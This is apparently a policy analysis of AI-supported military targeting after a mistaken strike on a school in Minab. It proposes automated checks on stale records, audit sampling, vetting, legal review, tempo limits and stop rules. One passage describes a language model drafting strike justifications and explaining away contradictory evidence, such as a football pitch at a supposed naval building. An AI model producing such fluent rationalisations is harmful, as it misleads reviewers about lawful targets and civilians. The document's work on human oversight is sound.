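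The simplest check uses dates. Each label in a folder depends on an observation, and a program can calculate how old that observation is. It has to use the date of the observation because an analyst can open and re-save an entry, which gives the record a newer date, without learning anything about the building. Staff reviewed the Minab entry several times after 2019, so a program that counted from the last review might have found nothing wrong.

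The program can also search for the target's coordinates in public maps, business listings and the force's own list of protected sites. The matching distance needs tuning, since a map may place a school at the street corner instead of on the building. If the program accepts only exact matches, it will miss that school, but if it accepts anything within 300 metres, it may flag many barracks just because they are near places like schools.

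For images, software lines up an old picture with a new one, allows for differences in season and shadow, and marks what has changed. LEVIR-CD, a public test set of 637 pairs of satellite images of Texas taken 5 to 14 years apart, gives some idea of how well this works. By 2022 the better programs found nearly 90 percent of the area where buildings had appeared or disappeared, and about 90 percent of what they marked was correct. Newer programs may do better, but the test covers only new and demolished buildings, and a reviewer needs to know about other changes too. The school in Minab was an old building with a new wall, a football pitch and painted walls. A program could score well on LEVIR-CD and still miss the new wall, the pitch and the paint.

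### The grain store, from flag to decision

Suppose a force runs these checks on the grain store two days before the planned strike. The label "ammunition storage" depends on a six-year-old report. Software detected trucks there yesterday, but trucks don't confirm that the building stores ammunition, so the program still treats the label as six years old. A business listing places a farmers' cooperative 40 metres away. The image comparison marks a new loading ramp and two missing guard posts.

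None of these findings proves much alone, and armies also build ramps. But the program flags the nomination because the listing contradicts the label and the label is old. It sends an analyst both images, the listing, and the date of each source.

The analyst holds the nomination and requests a month of images. The images show trucks without military markings and about thirty people arriving each morning. A colleague finds someone who knows the town and confirms that the cooperative stores grain there. The officer in charge of the list removes the target, and the analyst sends the correction to the agency responsible for the database. The work takes perhaps three hours, spread over a day and a half.

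The same flag could have led to a strike. If the new images had shown soldiers unloading crates at night, the army might have been hiding ammunition in the cooperative, and the building might still have been a lawful target. The lawyer would have needed a new estimate of civilian harm that included the thirty workers, and the planner would have had a reason to strike at night. The flag would still have been useful, because the old folder did not mention the workers.

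### What changed after Minab

After the school strike, Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available intelligence to show civilian activity around possible targets. It has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

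These changes address a gap. In March, Albergotti reported that military AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, and much less to re-examine fixed sites already in the files. It is unclear whether the new checks run on every target or only when an analyst starts them. If an analyst has to start them, software will still compare the images only after someone becomes suspicious.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative target database. This restriction is sensible, because a program that could rewrite the official record could also mislabel a hospital as an arms depot in every system that reads the record. But a flag in Maven may end up like the analyst's 2019 note, which was correct but in the wrong program. One command could drop a target while another kept planning with the old entry. Maven might also flag the same building at every refresh, until staff got used to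 dismissing the flag.

### The case for checking everything

Software can check every target and apply the same test each time. The human reviewers described earlier became less attentive within half an hour, and even ten civilian-harm specialists could not have examined all the targets struck in Iran. Automated checks can also run for years before a war, when there is time to act on the results.

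The data needed for a check often exists already. Reuters found the Minab school in a business listing, and a satellite photographed the area about 15 minutes before the reported time of the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That picture came too late for an orderly review, but the pitch had been visible for years. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope to prevent such errors by connecting databases and adding more AI, and an automated comparison with a service like Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine.

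Improvements also spread quickly. If developers find that the program misses schools with Persian names, they can fix the matching once and rerun it on the whole list that night, whereas retraining hundreds of analysts would take months. But a mistake in the program spreads just as fast. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily lead to "outsized problems" when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence.

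Checking every target also takes computing power. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing one of the department's biggest challenges because secret data needs secure machines. Mazol was talking mainly about training models, but image comparisons on a secret target list also need secure machines. Date checks and map searches need very little computing power, so a force could run them on every target and run image comparisons only on those it is most likely to strike.

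### How many false alarms staff can handle

Most target records are probably right, so even a good check will raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 percent of the records for the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days against Iran were wrong. Suppose also that the software flags 90 percent of those, that each flag takes two hours to resolve, and that a reviewer has 9.6 usable hours a day, as in the earlier staffing formula.

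| Correct records flagged by mistake | Flags per day | Reviewers needed | Flags that point to a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 15% | 54 | 12 | 6% |
| 30% | 105 | 22 | 3% |

Reviewing every target for an hour would take 36 people, so the software saves labour in all three cases, and the targets it does not flag still get an automated check. But in the last row, staff dismiss 97 of every 100 flags, and people who search for rare things tend to conclude that they are absent. The first day would also require more reviewers than the daily average suggests. If staff ran the checks only that morning, with 1,000 targets and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, they would need 33 reviewers, and many flags would still be unresolved when the missiles launched.

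An age limit can be worse than any row in the table, because if half the list depends on evidence older than the limit, the program flags half the list. The commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the war may have faced a similar problem. A force can reduce the load by combining signs, for instance by sending an old label to the front of the queue only if a map or image also contradicts it. But an old record about a place with no public listing would then move further back in the queue, even though it may be just as wrong.

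Someone also has to read the flags, because Maven does not remove targets by itself. Central Command has one civilian-harm specialist left, and Wes Bryant, a former head of assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told Turse that the centre now has little or no influence on operations. Intelligence analysts could read the flags instead, if their commanders give them time.

A record that someone dismissed a flag is also weak evidence of review, because pressing a "dismiss" button does not by itself demonstrate control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the same point about approval buttons to a congressional human rights commission in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

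### When no warning appears

A target without a flag may have passed every check. But the program may also have had no recent image or public listing to compare, or the target may have an error that the program is not designed to detect. If the screen looks the same in all these cases, staff will tend to treat the lack of a warning as clearance. Some Central Command staff reportedly did this before the Minab strike, expecting Maven to flag stale intelligence.

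A reviewer can still learn something from the lack of a flag, but how much depends on the kind of error. In the first row of the table, about 1 unflagged record in 940 would be wrong, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. The check would help much less with a change of use that leaves few traces, such as a clinic moving into an office block, if the software caught only 10 percent of such cases. If 1 record in 100 had this error before the check, about 1 in 105 unflagged records would still have it afterwards, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the lack of a flag.

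Adding software could even let more errors through. Suppose that reviewers who work alone catch 80 percent of wrong records. After the software arrives, they resolve every flag correctly but skim everything else, and catch only 20 percent of the errors there. The share of errors that get through is then:

(1 − share caught by software) × 0.8

If reviewers become less careful once software also checks the targets, the software has to catch 75 percent of the errors to match the old result, in which 20 percent got through. If it catches half, 40 percent get through, twice as many as without the software. If it catches half and reviewers stay as careful as they were, 10 percent get through. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, warned of less careful review when he told Albergotti that reliance on machine outputs risked "short-circuiting critical human review".

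### Shared data and persuasive reasons

A check cannot find an error that its own sources repeat. Defense One (2026) describes Maven as generating targets from public and closed information, apparently including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases in the closed portion. If the checking function reads the same databases, it will find the same false label and confirm it, much as two reviewers who trusted the same entry caught no more errors than one reviewer would have. Lists of protected sites can have this problem too. If staff compile the list from the database that labels the school a naval building, the school will not be on it.

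Public sources are more independent, but they can be incomplete or wrong. A village clinic may not be listed, and an enemy can add a false school to a map that anyone can edit. A listing is therefore a good reason to look at a building again, but it is not enough to justify clearing or striking the building without that second look.

Date checks and distance rules seem the best software checks to start with, although they would miss many errors. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the same commission that statistical AI can give very different outputs after small changes in its inputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation. An image comparison may therefore flag a building on Monday and not on Tuesday because the light has changed. Date checks and distance rules do not have this weakness, and an investigator can rerun them a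 year later.

Language models can find contradictions that a fixed rule would miss, for example by reading a local news story about a school's opening. They can also explain contradictions away. Asked why a naval building has a football pitch, a model might answer that sailors need exercise. That is plausible, but it would have been wrong in Minab. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes in Iran. A model asked for a justification will usually produce one, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that the strike is lawful. It is safer to have the model list the evidence against a target, with a date and a link for each item, and have a person open the sources, though the list may still omit the item that matters.

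### What would show that the new checks work

The most useful test would run the checks on old target records that investigators have since confirmed or corrected. Minab should be among them, but success there would prove little because the developers knew the answer when they built the functions, so the test also needs cases they have not seen. Testers should report detection and false-alarm rates separately for demolished buildings, changes of use and wrong coordinates, along with how often the program had nothing to compare. The accuracy figures published for Maven in 2024 do not help, because they measured how well it recognised objects.

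A second test would be to plant wrong records in an exercise and count how many reach the commander, with and without the software. This would measure how well the staff and the program together catch errors, and show whether people had started to skim the records.

The military would also have to reinvestigate some unflagged targets. If it examined 300 of them, chosen at random, and found no errors, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were wrong. To be as confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were wrong, it would have to examine about 3,000 and find no errors. At an hour per target, that would take about 40 analysts two weeks.

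Bloomberg's account, as The Yeshiva World summarises it, lists the new functions but gives no such rates. It adds that some defence officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors. A fall in mistaken strikes since February would not show that the new functions work. By July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was "mostly exhausted", so later strikes probably involved fewer old entries regardless of the software.

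Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers despite some terrible ones. This is a fair standard, since a check only has to improve on what staff managed without it. But unlike a car crash, which is usually reported, a mistaken strike may be recorded as a success. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of the operations that use them. The Pentagon has scrapped the database of civilian-harm incidents that could have helped answer that question.

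## What review would need at each stage, and methods for providing it

Many proposals for controlling military AI focus on the person who approves the strike. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) warns that this person can be "ornamental", and that rules about the last step draw attention away from earlier ones such as preparing the data. At the grain store and in Minab, someone could have corrected the record long before a commander saw it, and with far less effort.

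A force could divide the work as follows. In the last column, "tested" means that researchers have measured a method's effect in experiments, "used elsewhere" means that people rely on it in another field, and "proposed" means that it seems to exist only as a suggestion.

| Stage | Reviewer | What the reviewer may stop | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The owner of each record | Use of an expired record | Expiry dates, named owners | Partly in US rules; power to block proposed |
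| Detection | Image analysts and auditors | A detection, or a model that keeps failing | Audit samples, planted errors | Used elsewhere |
| Development | An intelligence analyst | A nomination | Mandatory vetting, with a judgment before the AI's answer | Judging first tested on small tasks; mandatory vetting proposed |
| Validation | A legal adviser | Approval of the target's legal status | Access to dated sources | Proposed |
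| Prioritisation | Planners and a civilian-harm specialist | A ranking | Testing the criteria | Used elsewhere |
| Approval and execution | The commander and the crew | A strike | Tempo limits, minimum times, power to abort | Limits and times proposed; power to abort in use |
| Afterwards | Investigators from outside the command | Further use of a tool or kind of record | Logs, harm investigations, stop rule | Used elsewhere |

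### Records that expire and have owners

US rules already include a kind of expiry date. In the 2016 edition of their manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell each command to set a maximum age for the intelligence behind a listed target. A target whose intelligence is older than the limit comes off the list, and the intelligence agencies should vet it again before it returns. Under a two-year limit, the six-year-old entry on the grain store could not have stayed on a list. But Central Command does not appear to have published the limit it used before the war with Iran.

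Renewing a record should require new evidence about the site, because an expiry date serves no purpose if a reviewer can extend it by confirming the old label. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine objected that the military kept revalidating the Minab school as a target after an analyst had raised concerns in 2019.

A single limit for every record would waste effort, because a runway rarely changes use, while a building at the edge of a base can change hands in a month. In the earlier example of a database with 100,000 entries, a one-year limit requires 67 analysts and a five-year limit requires 14. A force could keep the shorter limit for buildings in or near towns.

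The limit also has to block expired records from entering a strike list. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the war, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. With such a block, the commanders would have had to start with a shorter list. Commanders may sometimes have a good reason to strike an expired target anyway, so the rule could let them release it by signing for it and giving the reason. Signing for 300 targets one at a time would take hours and would at least make the commander aware of how many had expired.

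Each record also needs an owner whom other analysts can reach. The 2016 manual requires the author's contact details for target lists, but not for vetting. Naming a post would be better than naming a person, since people change jobs. It would also be better to keep a target off strike lists until any documented doubt about it is answered. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 could then have kept the target off those lists without persuading anyone first. Weak doubts would pile up too, so a second analyst should be able to dismiss them in writing.

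### Audits and planted errors

Analysts who check detections need the original image as well as the box the software drew on it. They should also search some images in which the software marked nothing, to find what it missed. They can reject a single detection, but somebody must also be able to withdraw a model from a region where it keeps failing. To make that decision, a force needs to know how many errors get past the software and the analysts together.

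An audit can estimate the error rate by having a separate team reinvestigate a random sample of finished cases, using evidence that the first team did not have. Accountants check invoices this way, and armies have long tested samples of ammunition before accepting a batch.

Suppose that auditors reinvestigate 299 nominations from a long list and find no errors. If 1 percent of the list were wrong, each nomination they drew would have a 99 percent chance of being right, and the chance of drawing 299 right ones in a row would be:

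0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If 1 percent of the list were wrong, a sample of 299 cases would be clean, meaning free of errors, less than one time in 20, and even less often if the error rate were higher. Statisticians describe a clean sample of this size as giving 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. With 298 cases, the chance of a clean sample is just over 5 percent, so 299 is the smallest sample that meets the standard. If the auditors find one error, they need a total of 473 cases, with no second error, to support the same conclusion.

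The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 80 percent, they need 373 clean cases. If they consult the same database as the first team, they may miss every error that comes from it, in which case no sample is large enough.

Even a perfect audit of a sample cannot verify each target on the list. A list of 10,000 nominations with an error rate just below 1 percent still contains almost 100 wrong ones. The grain store would have about a 3 percent chance of being in the sample, and if it were left out, reviewers would learn nothing about it. The law requires attackers to verify the target they are about to strike, and an average for the whole list cannot meet that requirement. According to the reports from Gaza, Israeli staff made this mistake when they stopped verifying individuals because a sample was 90 percent accurate.

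A list can also have a low overall error rate while one group of records has a high one. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 nominations depend on old entries, 75 of those 500 are wrong, and all the other nominations are right. The error rate for the list is 0.75 percent, which meets the standard, but the rate for nominations that depend on old entries is 15 percent. Auditors should therefore sample those nominations separately. If they find no errors in a sample of 59, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the group are wrong.

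Planted errors (also called seeded errors) measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. In airports, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A targeting staff could do the same with false detections, or with folders in which someone has changed the date of a source. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. If they catch 16 of 20, the range is 58 to 92 percent, so a few planted errors per month would not be enough to compare two teams.

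Planting errors carries a risk in targeting that it doesn't carry at airports, because a planted target could reach a weapon. In live work, the safest place for planted errors is the detection stage, if the software blocks them from becoming nominations. For later stages, a force could use a copy of the system with no connection to weapons, although reviewers who recognise a test may try harder than usual. Planted errors test only for the faults that somebody thought to plant, so a force also needs random audits, which can find others.

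### Vetting before seeing the AI's answer

During target development, an analyst from outside the team that built the folder should vet every fixed target and be able to hold the nomination. Under the 2016 manual, the intelligence agencies normally have ten working days to answer a vetting request, or 48 hours if it is expedited, and should receive about 20 targets at a time. Each agency votes on whether the target's description is accurate and abstains if it has no relevant expertise or intelligence, so a force should not count an abstention as support.

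The agencies base their votes on a review of the folder, so their analysts see the existing label before they form an opinion. It would be better to give an analyst the coordinates and recent images first, and ask what the place is and who goes there. The analyst would open the folder and see the label and the software's assessment only after recording an answer. At the grain store, that answer might have been "warehouse, trucks without military markings, about thirty people each morning". If the two descriptions differed, the nomination would wait until someone explained why.

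Small experiments outside the military support having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's label. Some forensic laboratories require a similar order. After the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, its laboratory began requiring examiners to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. For targeting, combining mandatory vetting with a first judgment made without the label is still only a proposal.

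The first judgment would be hard to keep fully independent. An analyst who has studied Iran's navy for years already knows the base at Minab. The targeting software might also choose which images the analyst receives, and so influence the analyst's judgment without showing its own. A fixed rule for choosing images, such as the three latest clear ones and one from each of the past five years, would prevent this.

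The 2016 manual recommends against skipping vetting, but it sets the usual batch size and response time because the agencies can vet only a limited number of targets. At ten working days per batch of 20, with one batch handled at a time, 1,000 targets would take 500 working days. But most of that time may be waiting. If one analyst at each of the four main agencies spent an hour on each target, they could vet all 1,000 in 125 working days. Each target may take longer than an hour, but a force that prepares its list in peacetime would probably have time for it.

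Mandatory vetting needs exceptions. The manual exempts military units and equipment whose function is clear, such as a tank battalion, and analysts would learn little by vetting those. It also allows for attacks on unvetted targets in a crisis. For such attacks, the force should keep a standing list of sensitive places and check each new target against it. The list is useful when a crew has ten minutes, provided someone built it beforehand from sources other than the target database.

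### A lawyer who can open the sources

In US practice, a legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the officer with validation authority decides whether to accept it. The recommendation has little value unless the lawyer can see when someone last observed how a target building was being used, and how the staff know who will be inside during the strike. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that decision-support systems show users how current the underlying data are and how much weight the system gives them. It also recommends that users never base a legal assessment on the system's output alone.

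A link from each statement in the folder to its dated source would provide much of this. The lawyer reviewing the grain store could have clicked on "ammunition storage" and found a six-year-old report. Lawyers are usually not trained to interpret satellite images, so they should not have to decide what the building is. They need the authority to send the folder back and keep the target off the list until an analyst has answered.

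The manual distinguishes two validations of a target, the first for planning and the second for attack, and months may pass between them. At the second, the lawyer could focus on what has changed since the first, which would be quicker than rereading everything. If nobody has looked at the site in the meantime, the lawyer has a reason to hold the target.

Having lawyers read the original intelligence would slow validation, particularly if few lawyers in a command have the clearance to do so. Commanders might also object that lawyers would second-guess analysts. A force could limit both problems by requiring this step only for places that civilians might use. The idea seems to be only a proposal so far, with no published trial of how many errors it would catch.

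### What the ranking leaves out

Planners cannot discuss every pair of targets on a long list, but they can examine the rule that ranks them. Suppose the software multiplies a target's military value, on a scale from 1 to 10, by its confidence that the target is what the file describes. The grain store scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, and the force has enough aircraft for everything above 6. The formula leaves out the age of the label. If a planner halves the confidence for any label more than three years old, the grain store's score falls to 3.6 and it drops off the day's list.

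The planners can repeat this with other missing factors, such as whether civilians leave at night or whether the target will still be there next week, each time checking which targets cross the cutoff. If 15 out of 200 do, they have 15 cases to discuss with a civilian-harm specialist, who should be able to hold the ranking until those discussions are finished. Engineers and economists often test their models this way. The test takes little time, but the planners have to think of the missing factor, and a commander can choose whichever formula puts a favoured target on the list. A record of the formulas tried would make that easier to notice.

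Older planning methods included some of these checks without any special procedure. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. He thinks it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system weighs the same factors. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend its autonomy rules to software used to develop targets, select weapons and recommend attacks. In the same article, retired general Bill Bender supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the tools improve.

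### Tempo limits, five seconds and the power to abort

The commander needs to see the date of the newest evidence, any unresolved objections, and what the force would lose by waiting a day. Formal authority over lethal force is not enough, because the commander who approved the strike on the grain store already had it. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to ensure that people keep this authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

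A limit on tempo would protect the earlier reviews. The force would decide beforehand how long a proper check takes for each kind of target, and would strike no more planned targets in a day than its reviewers had finished checking. Twenty reviewers who need an hour for each target can finish 192 a day, so any further target would have to wait unless the force added reviewers. A minimum time per file is easier to evade, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A commander could evade a tempo limit by declaring that a check takes ten minutes, so someone outside the command should set the times, using results from tests with planted errors.

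If the limit applied only from the first day of a war, a force could hit only 192 sites instead of 1,000, which would give the enemy time to empty the other 808. But if staff have already done the long checks in peacetime, a small team can confirm in a day that nothing has changed across the whole list. The ICRC recommends a looser version of the limit, "tactical patience", in which a force slows down at certain points to leave time for thought. Both remain proposals for AI-supported targeting.

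Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants Congress to set a much shorter minimum by law. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would apply to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, and operational commanders could waive it for a mission if they notified Congress.

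The number comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds form almost no picture of the traffic, and they gain little from having more than about seven. ARI also cites research in which people were worse at telling friends from enemies when position reports were about ten seconds late. That research tested the effect of outdated information, so it is weak evidence about the upper limit on useful thinking time.

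A legal minimum would prevent a force from fielding a system that gives its operator no chance to intervene, unless someone justified an exception. It would also take little time, since five seconds for each of 1,000 targets is 83 minutes of one person's time. Five seconds could matter more in combat between fast-moving weapons, and ARI accepts that an opponent without such a rule might gain an advantage.

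For planned strikes, though, a five-second minimum is too short to help. The 20-second checks that Israeli sources described would have met it, and so would a glance at the brief on the grain store. Five seconds might not be enough even in air defence. ARI says the Patriot crew that hit the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British board of inquiry estimated about a minute. If the board was right, the crew made the mistake despite having twelve times the proposed minimum.

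ARI accepts that time alone is not enough, so it also wants training, better interfaces and certification before the Pentagon buys a system. For certification, the supplier would have to list the training data and its gaps, the known failures, and the uses for which the system is unsuitable. Reviewers could use that list on any kind of strike, so certification may be the more valuable half of ARI's proposal. Again, no trial has tested whether certification would reduce mistaken attacks.

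The crew needs the power to abort and must know how the controls work. After the Tornado incident, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person had to act deliberately before they could fire. ARI recounts that before the second mistaken Patriot attack, an officer ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The officer either had not known this would happen or had forgotten. Crews should practise such commands under pressure. When a missile flies without a crew, someone else should watch the target and be able to redirect or destroy the missile in flight, if that type of missile allows it.

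### Incoming missiles and planned strikes

Some active protection systems on vehicles destroy an incoming rocket within milliseconds. Nobody can review the decision to fire as it happens, so people must set limits before they switch the system on. The ICRC's recommendations for autonomous weapons suit this case. They would limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the number of engagements, and use where civilians are present, and would require that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off. The reviewer approves these limits instead of each shot, and can refuse to turn on the automatic mode.

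The limits have to reflect local conditions. Before switching a Patriot battery to automatic mode, a commander should know which friendly aircraft may cross the area and whether the battery's communications work. In the Tornado case, a commander who knew about the missing communications equipment could have kept the system in manual mode or rerouted returning aircraft.

Delay in firing at an incoming missile may kill the people it is about to hit, whereas a planned strike can often wait a day. A launcher preparing to fire falls between the two. The crew attacking it may have several minutes to look for civilians, but cannot wait to hear from the intelligence agencies. A force could therefore waive a minimum review time for the launcher and still apply it to an old building in the same campaign.

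### Control through design

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, goes much further in moving control earlier. He argues that last-moment approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the person is tired, hurried and no better informed than the machine. His example is a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. If a soldier can recognise a dangerous van from its movements and timing, he says, designers can put those signs into a model. He sees no reason to expect a stressed soldier to do better when the situation is too unusual for the model.

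Someone also has to decide how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vans carry explosives, and a rule marks 90 percent of the dangerous vans and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It marks 45 dangerous vans and 95 harmless ones. That could be acceptable for choosing which vans to stop and search, but it would be unacceptable for choosing which to strike. Santoro thinks senior officials should settle such trade-offs in advance, so that the force can examine them and hold people responsible. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a sudden change in what it marked.

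Santoro's argument is largely right for missile defence, and air-defence forces already choose settings in advance. Little of this work delays the shot, although thorough design and testing may delay a new system by months. The argument is weaker for planned strikes, because it assumes that the reviewer has no more information than the system. An analyst with a week can order new images or find someone who knows the town. A threshold in a program cannot correct a false label, and designers cannot know the military advantage of an attack that nobody has planned yet.

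His plan for operators also depends on feedback. Operators can notice that a system is marking twice as many vans as it did yesterday, but they need audits or investigations that reveal which vans were harmless to notice that it has been wrong all along. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators who monitor for such failures prevent more harm than operators who approve each attack.

### Legal review throughout a system's life

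If design choices have so much influence, lawyers should review them too. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) divides a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment. Under this approach, a force would identify its legal duties while planning the system, then require designers to make the system's reasoning open to inspection. Developers would test the system against those requirements, and operators would learn how it works and what the law requires of them.

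A single review before first use can miss later changes. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later found ways to use it for targeting. Lawyers who had approved the first use would not have considered the second. Assaad and Dorsey think that Israel's Lavender and Gospel could have passed a formal weapons review, because the main problem was how staff used them and how many targets they produced. A useful legal review would therefore have to cover the program, the pace of work and the checks that staff make.

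Software changes too often for every update to get a full review. If a supplier releases an update every two weeks, lawyers would have 26 reviews a year, and they would either delay useful repairs or start approving updates without reading them. The ICRC suggests a more practical approach, repeating the review when a system gets a new use or when a change alters its function or effects. A new source of data for ranking targets would probably require another review, as would a move to another theatre of war, but a correction to the spelling of place names would not.

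Somebody must decide which updates qualify, and suppliers and commanders both have reasons to call a change minor. An independent test office could check a sample of those decisions. The Pentagon already has some of what this would require. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes a section of the 2026 defence act that orders a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert body, recommends an approach similar to Assaad and Dorsey's. HCSS's *Responsible by Design* describes the Commission's approach as building ethics and legal compliance into the whole life of a system.

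States already carry out weapons reviews, so this proposal extends an existing practice. Engineers also review aircraft and other dangerous equipment throughout its life. No published comparison shows how many targeting errors repeated legal review prevents. Even an excellent review of the software would not have revealed that a farmers' cooperative had moved in.

### Logs, investigations and a stop rule

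After a strike, investigators need to know what each reviewer saw. A useful log would record the software version, the sources each person opened, when the AI's answer appeared, and the reasons for overriding any warning. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. Computers can collect most of this information automatically, which is better than asking busy staff to write it down. Investigators should still interview people, because the log can show that an analyst opened an image but not whether they looked at it properly.

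The investigators should come from outside the command that carried out the strike, and they need evidence from the ground, such as witness statements and hospital records. They should also examine some strikes that nobody has complained about, because otherwise the force will learn mostly about mistakes in places with journalists and mobile phones. Aviation investigators similarly combine flight recorder data with witness accounts, though they usually have better access to the site.

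Such an investigation may take months, while the force goes on using the same tools and records. Brian Hudson therefore proposes a stop rule in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend use of the system for similar missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and explain publicly what part the system had played. He compares the rule to the "error budget" of software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service's failures exceed an agreed limit. Armed forces also pause the use of equipment after accidents, as the US military did when it grounded its Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023.

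The rule would keep a known fault from causing a second disaster and give commanders a reason to find the cause quickly. But it could slow operations enormously. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending it might have halted most of the campaign or sent staff back to slower methods that also produce errors. An enemy could also invent evidence of harm, or put civilians in danger, to make the force stop using a tool.

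Suspending Maven might also have failed to address the cause of the Minab strike, because staff who returned to their older methods would still have had the same outdated database. A pause would work better if it applied to whatever the first evidence pointed to, whether a program or a kind of record. After Minab, the military could have halted planned strikes on fixed sites whose use nobody had recently confirmed. One of CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab, said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, so such a pause could have begun in the first week of March.

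The rule would need a low threshold for starting a narrow pause, a higher one for suspending a whole platform, and clear conditions for ending either. The ICRC recommends that a force modify, re-test and review a faulty system before using it again. If the problem was old records, commanders could release each target from the pause once an analyst had checked it against a recent image. By the earlier estimate, 18 reviewers could re-check 1,000 targets in a day, so a narrow pause would not have had to last long.
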